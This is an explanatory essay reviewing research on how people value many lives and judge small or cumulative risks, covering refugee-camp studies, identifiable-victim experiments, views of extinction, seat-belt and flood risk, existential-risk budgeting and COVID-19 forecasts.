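People who are indifferent to the number of ducks in an oil pond may not treat human lives the same way, so psychologists have run similar experiments about refugees, patients and hungry children. In 1994 cholera spread among Rwandans who had fled to camps in neighboring Zaire. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) used the camps to test whether people think saving the same number of lives is less worthwhile when more people are in danger.

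### The small camp and the large camp

In one study, 54 students imagined that they were government officials in a small developing country. They considered two programs that would each supply enough clean water to save 4,500 refugees, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. They rated each program separately against a plan to improve roads or create jobs at home, on a scale from −6 to +6, with positive numbers favoring the refugees. The program for the small camp averaged 0.45 and the one for the large camp −0.20. At the end, 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 42% had no preference and 14% chose the larger one.

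In a second study, 162 students at the University of Oregon considered sending a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 people alive each day. The table shows their answers, except those of the 17% who wrongly thought that a plane would save substantially more people in the small camp.

| | Camp of 11,000 | Camp of 250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| People the plane would keep alive | 1,500 | 1,500 |
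| Share of the camp's water need it would meet | 45% | 2% |
| Average benefit rating, from 0 to 8 | 6.46 | 4.54 |
| Decisions to send the plane | 93% | 59% |

Fear of riots or reinfection doesn't seem to explain why the students preferred the small camp. A small supply of clean water could start a riot in a crowd of 250,000, and people who recovered could catch cholera again more easily there. But only one student in the first study mentioned riots. Seven mentioned reinfection, and several of them thought it was a reason to help the larger camp. In the second study, the large camp already had either 5% or 93% of the clean water it needed. Riots and reinfection are a much greater danger at 5%, yet the students marked the large camp down by about as much in both cases.

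The third study asked 165 students to imagine running a medical charity and name the smallest number of lives that a new treatment must save in a year to deserve $10 million. For 65% of them, the number rose with the death toll of the disease. Their median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Anyone who followed these medians would pay $10 million to save 9,000 people from the smaller disease but not to save 50,000 from the larger one. Another 28% gave the same number for every disease, with a median of 100. When the students later saw three treatments side by side, a majority ranked them by the number of lives saved.

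Only some of these results have been replicated. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the first two studies with 4,799 people recruited online in the United States and Britain. The result of the plane study was replicated both times. After allowing for other factors, camp size accounted for 62% of the variation in answers in one replication and 24% in the other, compared with 55% in the original. In all three replications of the study of the 4,500 refugees, participants preferred to save lives in the larger camp, the opposite of the original result.

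The percentages may explain why the two studies had different results. The questionnaire about the planes gave the share of each camp's need that a plane would meet, and an increase from 5% to 50% sounds far better than one from 5% to 7%. Slovic (2007) describes an experiment on airport safety in *If I look at the mass I will never act*. Students gave more support to equipment that would save 98% of 150 lives than to equipment that would save 150 lives. Even saving 85% of 150 lives got more support, so the students can't have been responding to the number of people saved. They probably found a high percentage easier to recognize as good.

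### Concern that slows and concern that falls

Slovic wanted to explain why the public repeatedly ignores genocide. He began with two defensible ways of valuing lives. In the first, every life counts equally, so saving 1,000 people is worth 1,000 times as much as saving one. In the second, very large losses count disproportionately more because they threaten a whole society's survival. He then drew two curves for how people seem to respond in practice.

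On one of the curves, concern keeps rising with the number of victims but does so more and more slowly. Slovic borrowed this shape from research on the senses, where the psychologist S. S. Stevens found that

felt magnitude = k × (actual magnitude)^β

Here k is a constant that depends on the units, and β is usually less than 1. In some studies of brightness β is 0.5, so a light must be four times as intense to look twice as bright. If deaths worked the same way, cutting a death toll from 2,000 to 1,000 would reduce the felt loss by √2,000 − √1,000, or 13.1 units. Cutting it from 99,000 to 98,000 would reduce it by only 1.6 units, so saving 1,000 lives would seem worth about eight times as much in the smaller disaster.

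Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite an experiment on how people perceive death tolls in wars, in which β was 0.32. At that value, a war that kills ten times as many people seems only about twice as large. But the result depended heavily on how the researchers presented the numbers. When they expressed the same losses as deaths per day, β rose to 0.99, meaning that perceived size was almost proportional to the number of deaths.

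On Slovic's other curve, concern is greatest for a single victim, starts to fall at two, and eventually collapses. He gives no formula for it, but a negative β produces a curve of roughly this shape. The table compares the possibilities using illustrative values of β, with concern for one victim set at 1.

| Victims | Every life counts equally (β = 1) | Concern slows (β = 0.5) | Concern falls (β = −0.2) |
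|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.8 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 0.25 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 1,000 | 0.06 |
| 8 billion | 8 billion | 89,443 | 0.01 |

When β is below 1, concern per life shrinks as the death toll rises, which is called psychic numbing. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton coined the term in the 1960s for the way rescue workers in Hiroshima turned off their feelings so that they could keep working. People with psychic numbing still think a larger disaster is worse than a smaller one. In compassion collapse, which is more extreme, total concern also falls, so a person may feel more about one death than about a million.

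Researchers do not always distinguish slowing concern from a collapse of concern. In *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*, Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues (2013) count the refugee studies among the evidence that compassion decreases as the number of victims increases. But slowing concern is enough to explain those studies, as the example of the 1,000 lives shows. Demonstrating a collapse requires an experiment in which people care less, or give less, when there are more victims to help.

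An article from the British Academy offers a model in which concern grows more slowly as deaths rise, not because feeling has a limit but because people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they know about. Most deadly events kill few people, so people can think of many that killed between 5 and 50 but hardly any that killed between 5 million and 50 million. If the model is right, every death toll beyond the worst disaster a person has heard of should seem about equally bad. The flood-plain residents Kates interviewed made a similar mistake about floods higher than any they had seen.

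### One child or a page of statistics

Much of the evidence for a collapse comes from experiments on charity. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey. The money came with a letter inviting them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and short description of a little girl, and others had statistics about hunger in Africa. Half of the people also read a brief lesson explaining that most of us react more strongly to a specific person than to statistics.

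| Average gift out of $5 | Letter about the girl | Letter with statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Without the lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| With the lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people more consistent, but only because they gave less to the girl. Small and colleagues point out that there is no correct amount to give, so, as with the birds, the experiment can't show which gifts were too large or too small.

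Two follow-up experiments had similar results. In one, people read about Rokia, a seven-year-old from Mali, and also saw the statistics. They gave $1.43 on average, far less than people who read only about Rokia and not reliably more than the $1.14 given by those who saw only the statistics. In the other, people who had just done some arithmetic gave less to Rokia than people who had just described their feelings, but the warm-up made no difference to how much people gave in response to statistics. These results imply that explaining the scale of a disaster could make readers care less, which is discouraging for anyone who writes about extinction.

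One possible reason is that a donor can save everyone at risk when the only victim is a single child. Jenni and Loewenstein concluded in 1997 that identified victims attract more help mainly because donors can save a high proportion of those at risk. If so, people favor Rokia for the same reason that they favored the small refugee camp.

But the effect itself is now in doubt. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) report a preregistered replication, with methods and analysis fixed in advance, that found no sign that people favored an identified victim. Identification explained about 6% of the variation in gifts in the original experiment and an estimated 0% in the replication, with a confidence interval that reached only 0.3%.

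News stories still seem to support the idea, but journalists pick them because they are moving, so they don't show how much a typical victim receives. The public sent more than $700,000 after a toddler known as Baby Jessica fell down a well in Texas, while most people in need receive no donations from strangers.

### One child, two children or eight

A stricter test of the falling curve gives every victim a name and a face and varies only the number of victims. In *The "identified victim" effect* and a companion paper, Kogut and Ritov (2005) asked people to help pay for treatment that would save either one sick child or a group of eight, at a cost of about $300,000 in either case. People gave far more to a single child than to the group. However, participants took numbers into account when they could compare them. When other people had to choose between giving to one of the eight and giving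 to the remaining seven, 69% chose the seven.

Västfjäll, Peters and Slovic then tested whether people give less to two victims than to one. They let Swedish students donate money they had earned in another experiment to Rokia, to a boy named Moussa, or to both children together. Students gave less to the pair than to either child alone and felt less positive about giving. Their feelings also correlated less strongly with their gifts, at 0.19 for the pair and 0.52 for each child alone. Västfjäll and colleagues published this line of research in 2014 as *Affect and Charity Is Greatest for a Single Child*.

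Later results vary widely. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's studies with 2,003 Americans and found that they were no more willing to contribute to a single identified victim than to a single unidentified one. This casts doubt on the claim that a single victim's face and name make people more generous. Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022), in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, found that published studies comparing one victim with several reported effects ranging from medium-sized drops in concern when there were several victims to no difference, and in one case a small increase.

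### Do people suppress their feelings?

Slovic attributes compassion collapse to a limit on how much people can feel. In 2011 Cameron and Payne proposed that people can feel more for larger groups but hold the feeling back when they expect it to be expensive or distressing. If so, the collapse should appear only when people expect to be asked for help.

Cameron and Payne showed 120 participants either one or eight children from Darfur, the region of Sudan where a civil war had driven many people from their homes. Some participants expected to be asked how much they would donate, while the others expected only to rate their feelings. Those who expected the donation question felt more compassion for one child than for eight, and the others felt more for the eight.

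Hagman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,177 Americans. Participants felt slightly more compassion for eight children than for one whether or not they expected to donate, and the number of children accounted for only 2% of the variation in compassion. The researchers found no trace of the interaction that Cameron and Payne had reported between the number of children and the expectation of donating. Telling people about the donation request may have changed their expectations too little, since 67% of those who were told expected to be asked, compared with 59% of those who were not told. But people who said they expected the request felt more compassion than the rest, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

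Slovic and Västfjäll, who favor the explanation based on limited feeling, were among the replication's researchers, but its result is awkward for them too. If feeling peaks at one victim because people can't feel more, it should have been weaker for eight children than for one in both groups. Participants were also no less willing to donate to eight.

The experiments therefore give much stronger evidence that concern grows more slowly as the number of victims rises than that it falls. A small rise in compassion from one child to eight still means much less compassion per child, and the plane study replicated strongly. But all the experiments on the collapse of compassion used very small groups, so finding a drop at two children, or no drop at eight, does not show how people feel about the deaths of millions.

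### How bad extinction seems

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He called the gap between the first two the First Difference and the gap between the last two the Second Difference. In a talk about the psychology of existential risk, Schubert (2018) explained that Parfit expected most people to think the First Difference was greater, because they would focus on the individuals who suffer and die. Parfit himself thought the Second Difference was greater, because extinction would also destroy humanity's future.

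Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The psychology of existential risk*, tested Parfit's prediction on 2,507 people from the British and American public and from British universities, using a slightly altered version of his three outcomes. Participants agreed that humanity should prevent its own extinction, but most did not think extinction uniquely bad. They saw a larger difference between no catastrophe and near-extinction than between near-extinction and extinction. By contrast, researchers who study threats from new technology commonly think extinction would be much worse than a catastrophe that humanity survives, according to a blog post of the same title by Schubert (2019).

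Psychic numbing isn't needed to explain why people judge the First Difference greater. In a world of 8 billion people, a war that kills 99% causes 7.92 billion deaths, and killing everyone adds another 80 million. Someone who feels the full weight of each death, and counts nothing else, should judge the First Difference 99 times greater. The Second Difference is greater only if people who would have been born later also count. If 800 billion of them would otherwise have lived, and only extinction would prevent their lives, the Second Difference is about 100 times greater.

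Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate death and suffering and pay less attention to the long-term consequences. Their participants judged extinction uniquely bad when it meant losing a utopian future. This could show that people had overlooked the future until somebody mentioned it, or that they had thought about it and expected it to be mediocre, because a description of utopia both brings the future to mind and makes it better than most people expect. Philosophers also disagree about whether it is a loss when possible people never come to exist. Someone who thinks it isn't has made no factual mistake, so it would be hard to call their answer a bias.

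### Concern and probability

None of these experiments measured how likely people thought a disaster was. The refugees already had cholera, the children were already hungry, and Schubert and colleagues asked people to suppose that each catastrophe had happened.

People who agree on every probability can still have very different priorities if their concerns differ. Suppose three people accept that there is a 1% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. Each danger has an expected death toll of 80 million. Someone who counts only deaths, and counts them all equally, will want to spend the same on preventing each. Someone whose concern follows the square root of the death toll will give the pandemic about three times as much weight. Someone who counts future generations will put extinction far ahead.

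Weak feelings could still affect forecasts indirectly. Slovic argues that information that carries no feeling means little to people and doesn't enter their judgments. If so, an outsider who feels nothing when reading "eight billion deaths" may never look into the question and may answer from a first impression. The forecast would be less informed, but there is no reason to think it would always be too low.

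Cameron and Payne's theory gives a more specific reason to expect low forecasts. People who fear they would have to make sacrifices in a catastrophe might find it easier to believe it won't happen. But Cameron and Payne measured compassion, not belief, and their result did not replicate.

The judgments about extinction may be better evidence about specialists than about outsiders. People who think extinction is uniquely bad have a strong reason to study it even if they think it unlikely, since a 1% chance of losing the whole future would matter a great deal to them. If everyone joined the field for this reason, specialists would have unusual values but ordinary estimates of the probability of extinction. Self-selection raises their estimates only to the extent that people join because they already think extinction is likely.

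## Seat belts, floods and small risks that add up

A low forecast could also come from bad arithmetic. The chance of extinction by 2100 combines the risks of many separate years, so a danger that looks negligible in each year may be considerable over the whole period. People who judge a long period by how safe a single year feels will give estimates that are too low, even if they are right about the yearly risk.

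The chance that an event happens at least once over a period is its cumulative risk. Suppose a flood has probability p of happening in any year, so the chance of a year without one is 1 − p. If the years are independent, meaning that a flood in one year makes a flood in another neither more nor less likely, we find the chance of n years without a flood by multiplying 1 − p by itself n times. Since a flood must happen either at least once or never,

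cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this to a flood with a 1% chance each year and compares the result with the shortcut of multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years.

| Period | Cumulative risk | Yearly risk × years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9.6% | 10% |
| 30 years | 26% | 30% |
| 50 years | 39% | 50% |
| 100 years | 63% | 100% |
| 200 years | 87% | 200% |

The shortcut gives the average number of floods, which is higher than the chance of at least one because some periods have several. Over 100 years the average is one flood, but about 37% of such periods have none.

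### When the formula fails

The formula also assumes that the yearly risk stays the same. If it falls from 1% to 0.1% after 20 years, perhaps because the town builds a better levee, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99^20 × 0.999^80, or about 25% instead of 63%. Extinction can happen only once, so for extinction the formula assumes the same risk in every year that humanity survives to see. Someone who expects the danger from a new technology to pass within a few decades can therefore give a much lower figure for the century than the formula does, without contradicting themselves.

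Uncertainty about the yearly risk also lowers the cumulative risk. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly risk of a disaster is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, which averages 1%. The risk over a century is then either 9.5% or 85%, which averages 47%, well below the 63% that the formula gives for a known yearly risk of 1%. The years aren't independent for this forecaster, because each safe year makes the lower rate more likely. So a person whose estimate for the century is lower than the formula's may not have made a mistake.

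A flood with a 1% chance of happening each year is usually called a "100-year flood," a name that can make people forget that the years are independent. An article by the American Meteorological Society, *With Floods or Baseball, It's a Game of Percentages*, warns that people may think a flood is more likely when none has come for nearly the stated period, and less likely when one has just happened. *Expressing Flood Likelihood* reports two experiments that gave some participants the likelihood as a return period and others as a probability, and varied how recently a flood had occurred. Participants given the return period treated a flood as "due" after a long gap. Someone who made the same mistake about asteroids would overestimate the danger after a long quiet period.

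The American Society of Civil Engineers (2026) charts how the risk of a 100-year flood grows with the years of exposure. It also objects that labels like "100-year flood" leave out how deep or fast the water will be on a particular street, which matters more to a household than the statistic.

### Forty thousand car trips

The best-known experiment on cumulative risk concerns cars. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, wanted to know why few American motorists wore seat belts although most knew that belts worked. They estimated that about 1 in 3.5 million trips ended in a death and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. The average American took about 800 trips a year, or 40,000 over 50 years of driving. Assuming that accidents strike trips randomly and independently, the chances over a lifetime are

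death: 1 − (1 − 1/3,500,000)^40,000 ≈ 1%

at least one disabling injury: 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^40,000 ≈ 33%

Researchers recruited 79 people, mostly students, through a University of Oregon newspaper. They told one group the risk of driving per trip and the other the risk over a lifetime. In the per-trip group, 10% (4 of 41) thought the information would change how often they wore a seat belt. In the lifetime group, 39% expected to wear one more often, and 78% supported a law requiring belts or air bags, compared with 54% of the per-trip group.

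However, the two groups also read different advice. People who saw the chances per trip read that wearing a belt was "just not necessary," while those who saw the lifetime chances read that it was "quite important," so some of the difference may come from the advice. When participants later saw both versions, 80% found the lifetime argument more convincing, but the advice may have influenced that judgment too.

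The experiment also doesn't show that the drivers had underestimated the risk. Slovic and colleagues didn't ask for estimates of the lifetime risk before revealing it, so they couldn't tell whether the figure surprised people or only made a familiar danger seem worth guarding against. They favored the explanation that people can worry about only so many things and therefore ignore risks close to zero. Experience strengthens the habit, because each safe trip without a belt saves effort and does no harm, and the effort of buckling up for a safe trip seems wasted.

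They supported this with an earlier experiment in which people managed an imaginary farm and decided whether to insure it against five natural hazards. Each policy cost $500, and the average loss from each hazard was $495.

| Chance of the hazard | Loss if it happened | Share who bought insurance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $247,500 | 33% |
| 1% | $49,500 | 45% |
| 5% | $9,900 | 52% |
| 10% | $4,950 | 49% |
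| 25% | $1,980 | 73% |

Players would have lost the farm only from the largest loss, yet they insured against it least. Economic theory at the time predicted the opposite, since insurance is most useful against losses that people can't bear. But the players knew the probabilities, so their mistake was in how they responded to the risk, and the result is little evidence of what they would have forecast.

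A consistent driver should make the same decision about wearing a seat belt whether they consider one trip or a lifetime of trips. Suppose a belt halves the risk of death and the driver would pay $50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk. The belt is then worth about 71 cents on each trip, which is probably more than the driver would pay to avoid a few seconds' effort. Over 40,000 trips it is worth about $28,600, but the driver also has to buckle up 40,000 times. A driver who changes their mind on hearing the lifetime figure must have been ignoring the benefit on each trip.

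### From attitudes to behavior

A federal road safety agency later paid for a larger test. Schwalm and Slovic (1982), in *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials*, assigned 285 people to eight groups. Five groups received television messages, radio messages or both, in which an announcer explained that Americans make more than 45,000 car trips in a lifetime and that one in three people would be seriously injured. The other three groups received a message about seat belts that didn't mention the risk, a film about drunk driving, or nothing.

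A month later, 31% of the people who had received both the television and radio versions reported wearing belts more often, compared with 6% of those who had received no message. Attitudes generally improved most after the messages about lifetime risk. Observed belt use rose sharply during the experiment, but the researchers could not attribute the increase to any message. They suspected that taking part in the study and their method of observation had affected the result. In a separate study that observed people arriving at and leaving meetings, short messages about the risk of injury also had no effect on belt use.

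The announcer's "one in three" was also more frightening than the evidence justified. The original estimate counted any injury that disabled a person beyond the day of the accident, and it applied the average risk to every driver. Slovic seems to have lost confidence in persuasion by 1985, when he published a *Wall Street Journal* editorial titled *Only new laws will spur seat-belt use*.

### Flood risks over a mortgage

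The seat-belt research left open whether people add up risks badly or never think to add them up. De La Maza, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Cumulative Risk Perception from Judgments and Choices*, asked people to judge the cumulative risk of floods and then to choose whether to insure. One group severely underestimated the risk and another moderately overestimated it. Those who underestimated it also made riskier insurance choices.

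Multiplying a 1% yearly risk by 30 years would produce a moderate overestimate of this kind, 30% instead of the correct 26%. Answering with something close to the yearly figure would produce a severe underestimate. If most people in a survey multiplied, the median would be slightly too high even if a minority gave answers that were too low by a factor of 20 or more. The average could be close to 26% even if hardly anyone gave the right answer.

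Giving people the cumulative figure changes their choices. In a set of experiments summarized by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, participants repeatedly chose between a small certain loss, like an insurance premium, and a 1% chance of a much larger one. With real money at stake, more of them chose the certain loss when they saw the cumulative risk over many rounds. The difference persisted after rounds without a disaster, although Slovic and colleagues had feared that safe experience might weaken the effect with seat belts.

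Stating a risk over a longer period is persuasive only if the resulting number is large enough. A 1% yearly chance of flooding becomes a more persuasive 10% over ten years. But at 0.1% a year, the risk over a decade is still only 1%, so the researchers suggested that insurers might instead quote an 18% chance over 200 years. Nobody stays in a house for 200 years, so it is hard to say that this figure corrects a householder's mistake. It could lead people to pay too much for protection, although participants did give a cumulative risk somewhat less weight when it covered a longer period. The researchers also acknowledged that people may expect real risks to change over time, as flood risks probably will with climate change.

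### Adding up different dangers

Small risks also add up across different dangers in the same period. In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) had people choose between bets on a single event and bets on a series of events. Their choices suggested that they judged a series by the probability of its parts. They overestimated the chance that all the events would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

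Someone who adds up a list of unlikely dangers may underestimate the total risk, while someone who describes a catastrophe as a chain of likely steps may overestimate its probability. If seven independent steps each have a 90% chance, the chance that all of them happen is only 48%. Specialists and outsiders can both make either error, depending on whether they imagine many ways for a disaster to happen or one way that requires many things to go wrong.

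A related experiment by Karmarkar and Kupor (2023) suggests that a detailed list can make a danger seem less likely. Participants read that people had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Those who also read how the 58% was divided among seven kinds of flea thought infection less likely than those who read about one kind. When other psychologists repeated the experiment, most people who saw the list still gave answers near 58%, but a minority gave very low ones. Some had averaged the seven figures instead of adding them. The effect disappeared when participants first solved a similar addition problem, so it probably doesn't affect people who are used to working with probabilities.

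Judging small dangers one at a time can also make the total too high. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), which Yudkowsky cites, found that people overestimate how often rare causes of death occur. Suppose ten dangers each have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity by 2100, and someone judges each at 0.5%. Their total would be about 5% instead of about 1%. That error is most of the gap between the superforecasters' 1% and the specialists' 6% in the 2022 tournament. The comparison is only illustrative, because the 1978 study didn't ask about extinction.

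### Dividing a budget among extinction risks

Only one of these lines of research has asked about extinction itself. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, studied how people divide money among several dangers, any one of which could end humanity. Humanity survives only if it survives them all, so for independent dangers

chance of survival = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × …

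where each s is the chance of surviving one danger. Suppose there are two dangers, and humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one and a 40% chance of surviving the other. Its overall chance is 1.6%. One project would raise the 4% to 9%, and another would raise the 40% to 80%. The larger improvement looks better, but the overall chances are

9% × 40% = 3.6%

4% × 80% = 3.2%

The smaller improvement is better because it multiplies the chance of survival by 2.25, while the larger one only doubles it. If the money can be split, it is better still to spend some on each danger. Suppose each improvement is proportional to the money spent on it. Then putting 60% of the budget into the danger with a 4% chance of survival and 40% into the other raises the chances of surviving them to 7% and 56%, for an overall chance of 3.92%.

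Elga and colleagues proved a general rule for such cases. It uses the ratio of the current chance of surviving each danger to how much that chance would rise per dollar. Dangers with lower ratios should receive more money, and those with high enough ratios should receive none. In the example, with money measured in units of the whole budget, the ratios are 0.04/0.05 = 0.8 and 0.40/0.40 = 1, so the first danger gets somewhat more than half.

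In Experiment 1, 783 Americans recruited online imagined running an organization for reducing existential risk. In each of six problems, they divided $100 million among three dangers after reading how likely each one was and how much the money would reduce its probability. The researchers drew these probabilities and reductions at random from a wide range.

On average, people spread the money more evenly than the best plan did. They gave more to dangers that the money could reduce most, as they should, but responded much less to the chance of survival. Elga and colleagues measured this by fitting a simple rule, with one weight for each factor, to the best plans and then to people's choices.

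| Weight in the fitted rule | Best plan | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2, survival wording | Experiment 2, multiplier shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much the money reduces the danger | 2.98 | 2.39 | 2.94 | 3.31 |
| Low chance of survival | 3.63 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

Experiment 2 tested whether better explanations would help. One group of 797 people read about the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance that it would happen. Another group of 492 also saw how many times the whole budget would multiply that chance, such as 2.25 in the example above. Both groups allocated the budget much as people had in the first experiment. The multipliers seem to have confused people, since 59% of those who saw them failed a check question, compared with about a third in the other versions. Across both experiments, 2,072 people passed the check.

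These experiments test how people allocate money. Participants never estimated a probability, and how well someone divides a budget doesn't show how well they forecast. Elga and colleagues note that they tested members of the public, not policymakers, and that in reality each extra dollar usually achieves less than the last.

Ignoring the baseline chances matters mainly when survival is unlikely. Suppose one danger has a 1% chance of ending humanity and another has a 5% chance. The overall chance of survival is then 94.05%. Cutting the larger risk by half a percentage point raises this to 94.55%, and cutting the smaller one by the same amount raises it to 94.53%. The mistake would therefore make very little difference to anyone whose estimates resemble those in the tournament, including specialists. At such low risks, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly the sum of the separate chances,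 and people find that kind of problem easier.

### Asking about a century directly

A question about extinction by 2100 removes part of the difficulty because it states the period. Drivers had no reason to think about 40,000 trips until a researcher mentioned them, but "by 2100" gives forecasters a reason to think about the whole period. Still, some people severely underestimated cumulative risk even when De La Maza and colleagues asked for it directly.

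Someone who gave the risk for a single year instead of the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 would be too low by a factor of nearly 78. Comparative optimism produced a gap of only about 1.5 times in the estimated odds of COVID-19 infection. Answering with a single year's risk is therefore the strongest candidate so far for a bias big enough to explain the general public's low forecasts.

Failing to add up small yearly risks is a weaker explanation of the superforecasters' 1%. If the yearly risk is constant, 1% by 2100 means about 1 in 7,800 each year, and the specialists' 6% means about 1 in 1,260. At these levels, multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years is nearly exact, since 78 × 1/1,260 is 6.2%, so mishandling the formula can't turn 6% into 1%. A forecaster would have to ignore most of the years, and superforecasters are used to questions with deadlines. If they are wrong, they have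 more likely misjudged the yearly risk.

Working up from a yearly figure could also make forecasts worse. Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 10,000, but over 78 years the first comes to 7.5% and the second to 0.8%. Someone who starts with the wrong one will be off by a factor of almost ten, even with perfect arithmetic. If people tend to overestimate very small risks, as they did with rare causes of death, the final figure will be too high.

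Researchers can detect neglect of time by asking about several periods, as surveys on extinction have done with 50, 100 and 500 years. If the yearly risk is constant, someone who gives 1% for 50 years should give about 9.6% for 500. Someone who gives 1% for both either ignored the length of the period or believes that nearly all the danger lies in the next 50 years. Even if they admit to ignoring it, the answers alone can't show whether they underestimated the risk over 500 years or overestimated it over 50.

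## Forecasts of the 2009 and 2020 pandemics

Researchers can check pandemic forecasts against the death toll within a few years, which nobody can do with forecasts of extinction. In 2020 nearly everyone expected too few deaths from COVID-19. In 2009 the British government had planned for a worst case of 750,000 deaths from pandemic flu, but swine flu killed 457 people in the country.

### British experts and laypeople in April 2020

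*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 British laypeople two weeks after the United Kingdom went into lockdown. The experts were epidemiologists, statisticians, mathematical modelers, virologists and clinicians. Each participant made four forecasts for the end of 2020. The table gives the median answers for experts and laypeople, and separately for the quarter of laypeople who did best on a test of numeracy.

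| Forecast | Outcome | Experts | Numerate laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

The number of deaths was 2.5 times the experts' median forecast and 3.8 times the laypeople's, so laypeople expected two-thirds as many deaths as experts did. The gap was much wider for infections, which were 1.6 times the experts' median and about 25 times the laypeople's. The researchers estimated the number of infections by dividing the number of deaths by the estimated fatality rate.

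But laypeople overestimated the fatality rate, with medians 3 times too high for the United Kingdom and 11 times too high for the world. Many may have been thinking of confirmed cases instead of infections. Tests were scarce that spring and went mostly to seriously ill people, so confirmed cases were far fewer than infections and a larger share of them ended in death. That would explain why laypeople's estimates were too low for infections and too high for the fatality rate. Whatever the reason, the public did not underestimate the danger to someone who caught the virus. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts may have done well on these questions simply because they had seen early estimates of the fatality rate.

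For each question, participants also gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer. Well-calibrated people's ranges would have contained it on three of the four questions on average. The experts' ranges did so on 1.8, those of numerate laypeople on 0.7 and those of laypeople as a whole on 0.5. For UK deaths, 36% of experts and 10% of laypeople gave a range that contained the outcome. The design probably made everyone look somewhat overconfident, because people who have just named a single figure tend to give too narrow a range around it.

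The researchers recruited the experts through social media, and only 19 of them were epidemiologists, so the survey is weak evidence about the scientists who advised the government. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022), a study of 41 infectious disease modelers in the United States, is a better test of specialists. McAndrew and Reich ran 13 surveys between February and May 2020, and about 19 modelers answered each one. In the first four surveys, the modelers' combined forecast of the number of cases at the end of the week was on average 51% too low. In the other nine, the average error was 2.5%.

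The modelers also forecast how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020. Their central forecasts ranged from 150,000 to a little over 250,000, all below the reported toll of 336,802. But on 16 March, when the country had reported fewer than 200 deaths, they put the chance of a toll above 250,000 at 45%. In all five surveys that asked the question, the toll fell inside the range they gave.

The public made worse forecasts in other early surveys. Recchia and colleagues mention a German survey from mid-March. Sixteen days later, the number of deaths in Germany passed the survey's median forecast for the whole year. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a British survey from the same month, found that both healthcare workers and other respondents underestimated the scale and length of the pandemic, though healthcare workers came closer.

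### Straight lines and doublings

One reason for low forecasts early in an epidemic is exponential growth bias, the tendency to extend growth in a straight line when it is really multiplying. Suppose a country has 974 cases and the number doubles every three days. Someone who sees 974 new cases in the first three days, and expects 974 more in every three days after that, will forecast 10,714 cases after 30 days. The right answer, after ten doublings, is

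974 × 2^10 = 997,376

In the experiment in *Intuition and exponential growth*, most participants gave answers closer to linear than to exponential growth. The median answer was 15,000 when they read that cases were growing by 26% a day, and 256,000 when they read that cases doubled every three days, which is almost the same rate. Even the higher median was only about a quarter of the true figure. The bias was weaker for slower growth. When cases doubled every eight days, the median was 15,000, slightly above the correct 13,105.

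Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, found the same bias in Americans' estimates of the real epidemic's growth. In March 2020 they asked people recruited online to estimate the number of cases on each of the previous five days. The participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. In another experiment, the researchers told participants the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days. Some participants forecast the number 15 days ahead directly, while others first estimated it at four points along the way. The second group's forecasts were 173% higher.

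*Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the plan for a review of this research, notes that the bias also appears in people with an advanced education in mathematics. The bias may have contributed to the American modelers' low forecasts in the first weeks, but the number of reported cases also depended on how fast testing expanded, which nobody could have predicted from the growth of the virus.

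Extending the doublings can mislead people just as badly. In the example above, another 30 days at the same rate would produce about a billion cases. Epidemics slow down as people become immune or start avoiding one another, so a forecaster has to judge both how fast cases are growing and when growth will slow. An outsider who expects an early slowdown may forecast too few deaths even if they understand exponential growth.

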